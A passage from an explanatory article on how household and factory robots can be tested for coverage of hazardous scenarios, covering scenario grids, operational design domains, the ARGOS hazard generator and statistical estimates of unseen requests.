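Bhatt and colleagues also used grids in a second task, in which a person and a robot worked on the same three objects. One grid was based on the length of the robot's path and the time spent waiting, so the search covered the robot's behavior as well as its surroundings. They recreated four failures on a real arm, with a person copying the simulated movements. In one, the robot headed for the same object as the person and had to turn back. These demonstrations show that the failures can happen, but they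 don't measure how often. Bhatt and colleagues note that a study with people moving freely would need very many participants to observe such rare events.

Each added measure also multiplies the number of cells in the grid. Two measures with 25 and 100 levels give 2,500 cells. A third with 100 levels would raise this to 250,000, of which 10,000 scenarios could fill at most 4%. Both studies searched for slow or unfinished tasks, so to cover dangerous behavior, a tester would have to replace task time with a measure of harm, such as a force margin or spilled liquid.

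### What a kitchen catalog would list

Choosing which parameters to vary is harder than covering the combinations of their values. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes a robot that puts a pot back on the stove after a person has poured out the boiling water. The robot works well in a user study. In a home where the stove is far from the sink, the person forgets to empty the pot, and the robot drops it because the full pot is too heavy to hold at arm's length. A catalog would include this accident only if it listed the distance between stove and sink, the contents of the pot, and whether the person forgets to empty it.

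*Property-Based Testing in Simulation for Verifying Robot Action Execution in Tabletop Manipulation* (Sohail, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2021) describes a test generator that offers a starting point. Its test configuration lists rooms, locations, surfaces, objects to pick up, surfaces to put them on and obstacles on the floor. The software places the objects at random and checks each action against stated properties. After a grasp, for example, the object must be in the gripper and no other object may have moved. The configuration has no separate entries for people, temperature or the contents of a container.

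It also describes only the start of a task, although a robot changes its surroundings as it works. Farm machines do too, so the agricultural ODD is a useful precedent. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) starts from the three categories of a driving ODD (scenery, environment and moving objects) and adds work processes. A process entry lists a condition before the work, a trigger and a condition afterwards. For example, the crop is 70 cm high, a cutter bar passes, and the crop is then 20 cm high.

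The same format would suit a kitchen, where a cold pan heats up after someone turns on the burner. The table adapts the format to a kitchen and a factory workcell, using illustrative entries that are not part of any published ODD.

| Category | Household kitchen | Factory workcell |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Height of counters, distance from sink to stove, power sockets | Workbench, fixtures, scanner fields |
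| Environment | Lighting, steam, wet surfaces | Lighting, dust, oil |
| People and animals | Adults, children, pets, visitors | Trained workers and their permitted positions |
| Objects | Weight, friction, fragility, temperature, contents | Approved parts and tools |
| Processes | A full cup becomes empty, a dry floor becomes wet | A loose part becomes a fastened one |
| Instructions | Permitted actions, objects and destinations | A fixed set of programs |

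Felske and colleagues also exclude anything their ODD does not mention and include every variety of what it does. If a kitchen ODD listed "mugs", it would include every mug, full or empty, unless it added a limit such as "no more than three-quarters full". This keeps the list short, but the developer has to test a wide range of cases for each general word on it.

One way to find gaps is to compare the operational design domain (ODD) with scenarios and revise whichever is wrong. In an invented example, the ODD for an autonomous tractor initially covers all fields in Europe. A scenario in the Alpine foothills leads to a 10% slope limit, a winter scenario leads to the exclusion of snow, and the ODD is eventually narrowed to fields in Germany. It also excludes people at least 2 m tall, because the imagined software might mistake them for trees.

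Narrowing an ODD only on paper is dangerous, since a tall person it excludes can still walk into the field. An ODD that excludes toddlers likewise protects them only if a gate keeps them out of the kitchen, or if the robot recognizes them and responds safely. The developer still has to test what happens when someone breaks the stated conditions.

### Hazards from attributes and standards

Once the catalog lists objects and their attributes, software can help derive hazards from them. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules in which experts link people, objects and actions to risky attributes. Given the instruction to deliver hot soup while a child is playing, the software finds in these rules that children move suddenly and that a delivery has to be steady. It then prompts a language model to describe how up to three such factors could together cause harm. In this example,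 the robot stops abruptly for the child, and the soup splashes out and scalds the child.

A second stage uses the robot's physical limits and relevant passages from the household-robot standard ISO 13482 to produce a requirement that a tester can check. In the soup example, the requirement is to limit deceleration when the robot is carrying something hot and might hit someone. If each hazard were analyzed separately, the requirement would probably be to stop for the child as fast as possible.

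ARGOS generated 365 hazards from 48 starting scenarios. In a blind comparison of 108 hazards from three methods, three reviewers rated how well each method uncovered rare risks. ARGOS averaged 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.4 for a language model without the attributes and 5.3 for the same model with instructions to reason about the physics. A language model gave the resulting requirements an overall score of 7.97 for the full system, 7.85 without the standard and 7.28 without the attributes, so the attributes seem to contribute more than the text of the standard.

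These ratings measure the quality of the hazards, not the share of all hazards found. A developer could test all 365 and report full coverage of the list, but nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare it with. If the experts who wrote the rules overlooked an attribute, every hazard that depends on it could be missing. Chen and colleagues present ARGOS as an assistant for experts, not a replacement.

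### Open-ended instructions

The most fundamental objection to coverage is that a household robot may receive any instruction. In traditional hazard analysis, engineers start from a fixed list of functions and work out what could go wrong with each. Chen and colleagues argue that this cannot work for a robot that accepts open-ended language, because the tasks and their interactions with the surroundings are effectively endless. Ten factors at five levels give a finite number of combinations, but a user can always ask for something that no factor describes.

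A developer could make coverage easier by limiting the instructions a robot accepts at first. Suppose the robot accepts only combinations of 12 actions, 40 objects and 10 destinations. At one minute per rollout, a simulator could run each of the 4,800 possible instructions once in 80 hours. If the simulation results and early use are good enough, the developer can add another object, which adds 120 instructions. The tractor example shows the initial restriction, but adding instructions gradually is an inference from it.

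Widening the tests adds more cases once objects can affect one another. If each test also places one of the other 39 objects beside the target, the original list grows to 4,800 × 39 = 187,200 cases. A 41st object then adds 9,600 cases, because it can be either the target or the neighbor. Pairwise testing would reduce these numbers but could miss hazards that involve three factors at once.

The reply works well for a factory workcell, where the employer controls the parts, the programs and who may enter. It works less well at home, because a filter on instructions cannot control what is on the counter or who is in the room, and "put the cup away" may mean something different in every kitchen. The filter also needs testing, since it has to recognize a forbidden request in many wordings. After the developer retrains the policy, the catalog remains useful, but the old test results may no longer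 hold.

Records of real use could show how much the list still lacks. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the probability that the next request is of a new kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of requests. If 150 kinds of request occur exactly once among 10,000 requests, about 1.5% of future requests will be of a new kind. A robot that receives 50 requests a day would receive a new kind of request about five times a week.

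An endless list therefore does not rule out measuring coverage of real use. But the result depends on which requests count as the same kind, and the unfamiliar 1.5% may include a large share of the dangerous requests. The estimate also applies only to homes like those in the records. A manufacturer whose records came from adults living alone would need new records before selling the robot to families with small children.
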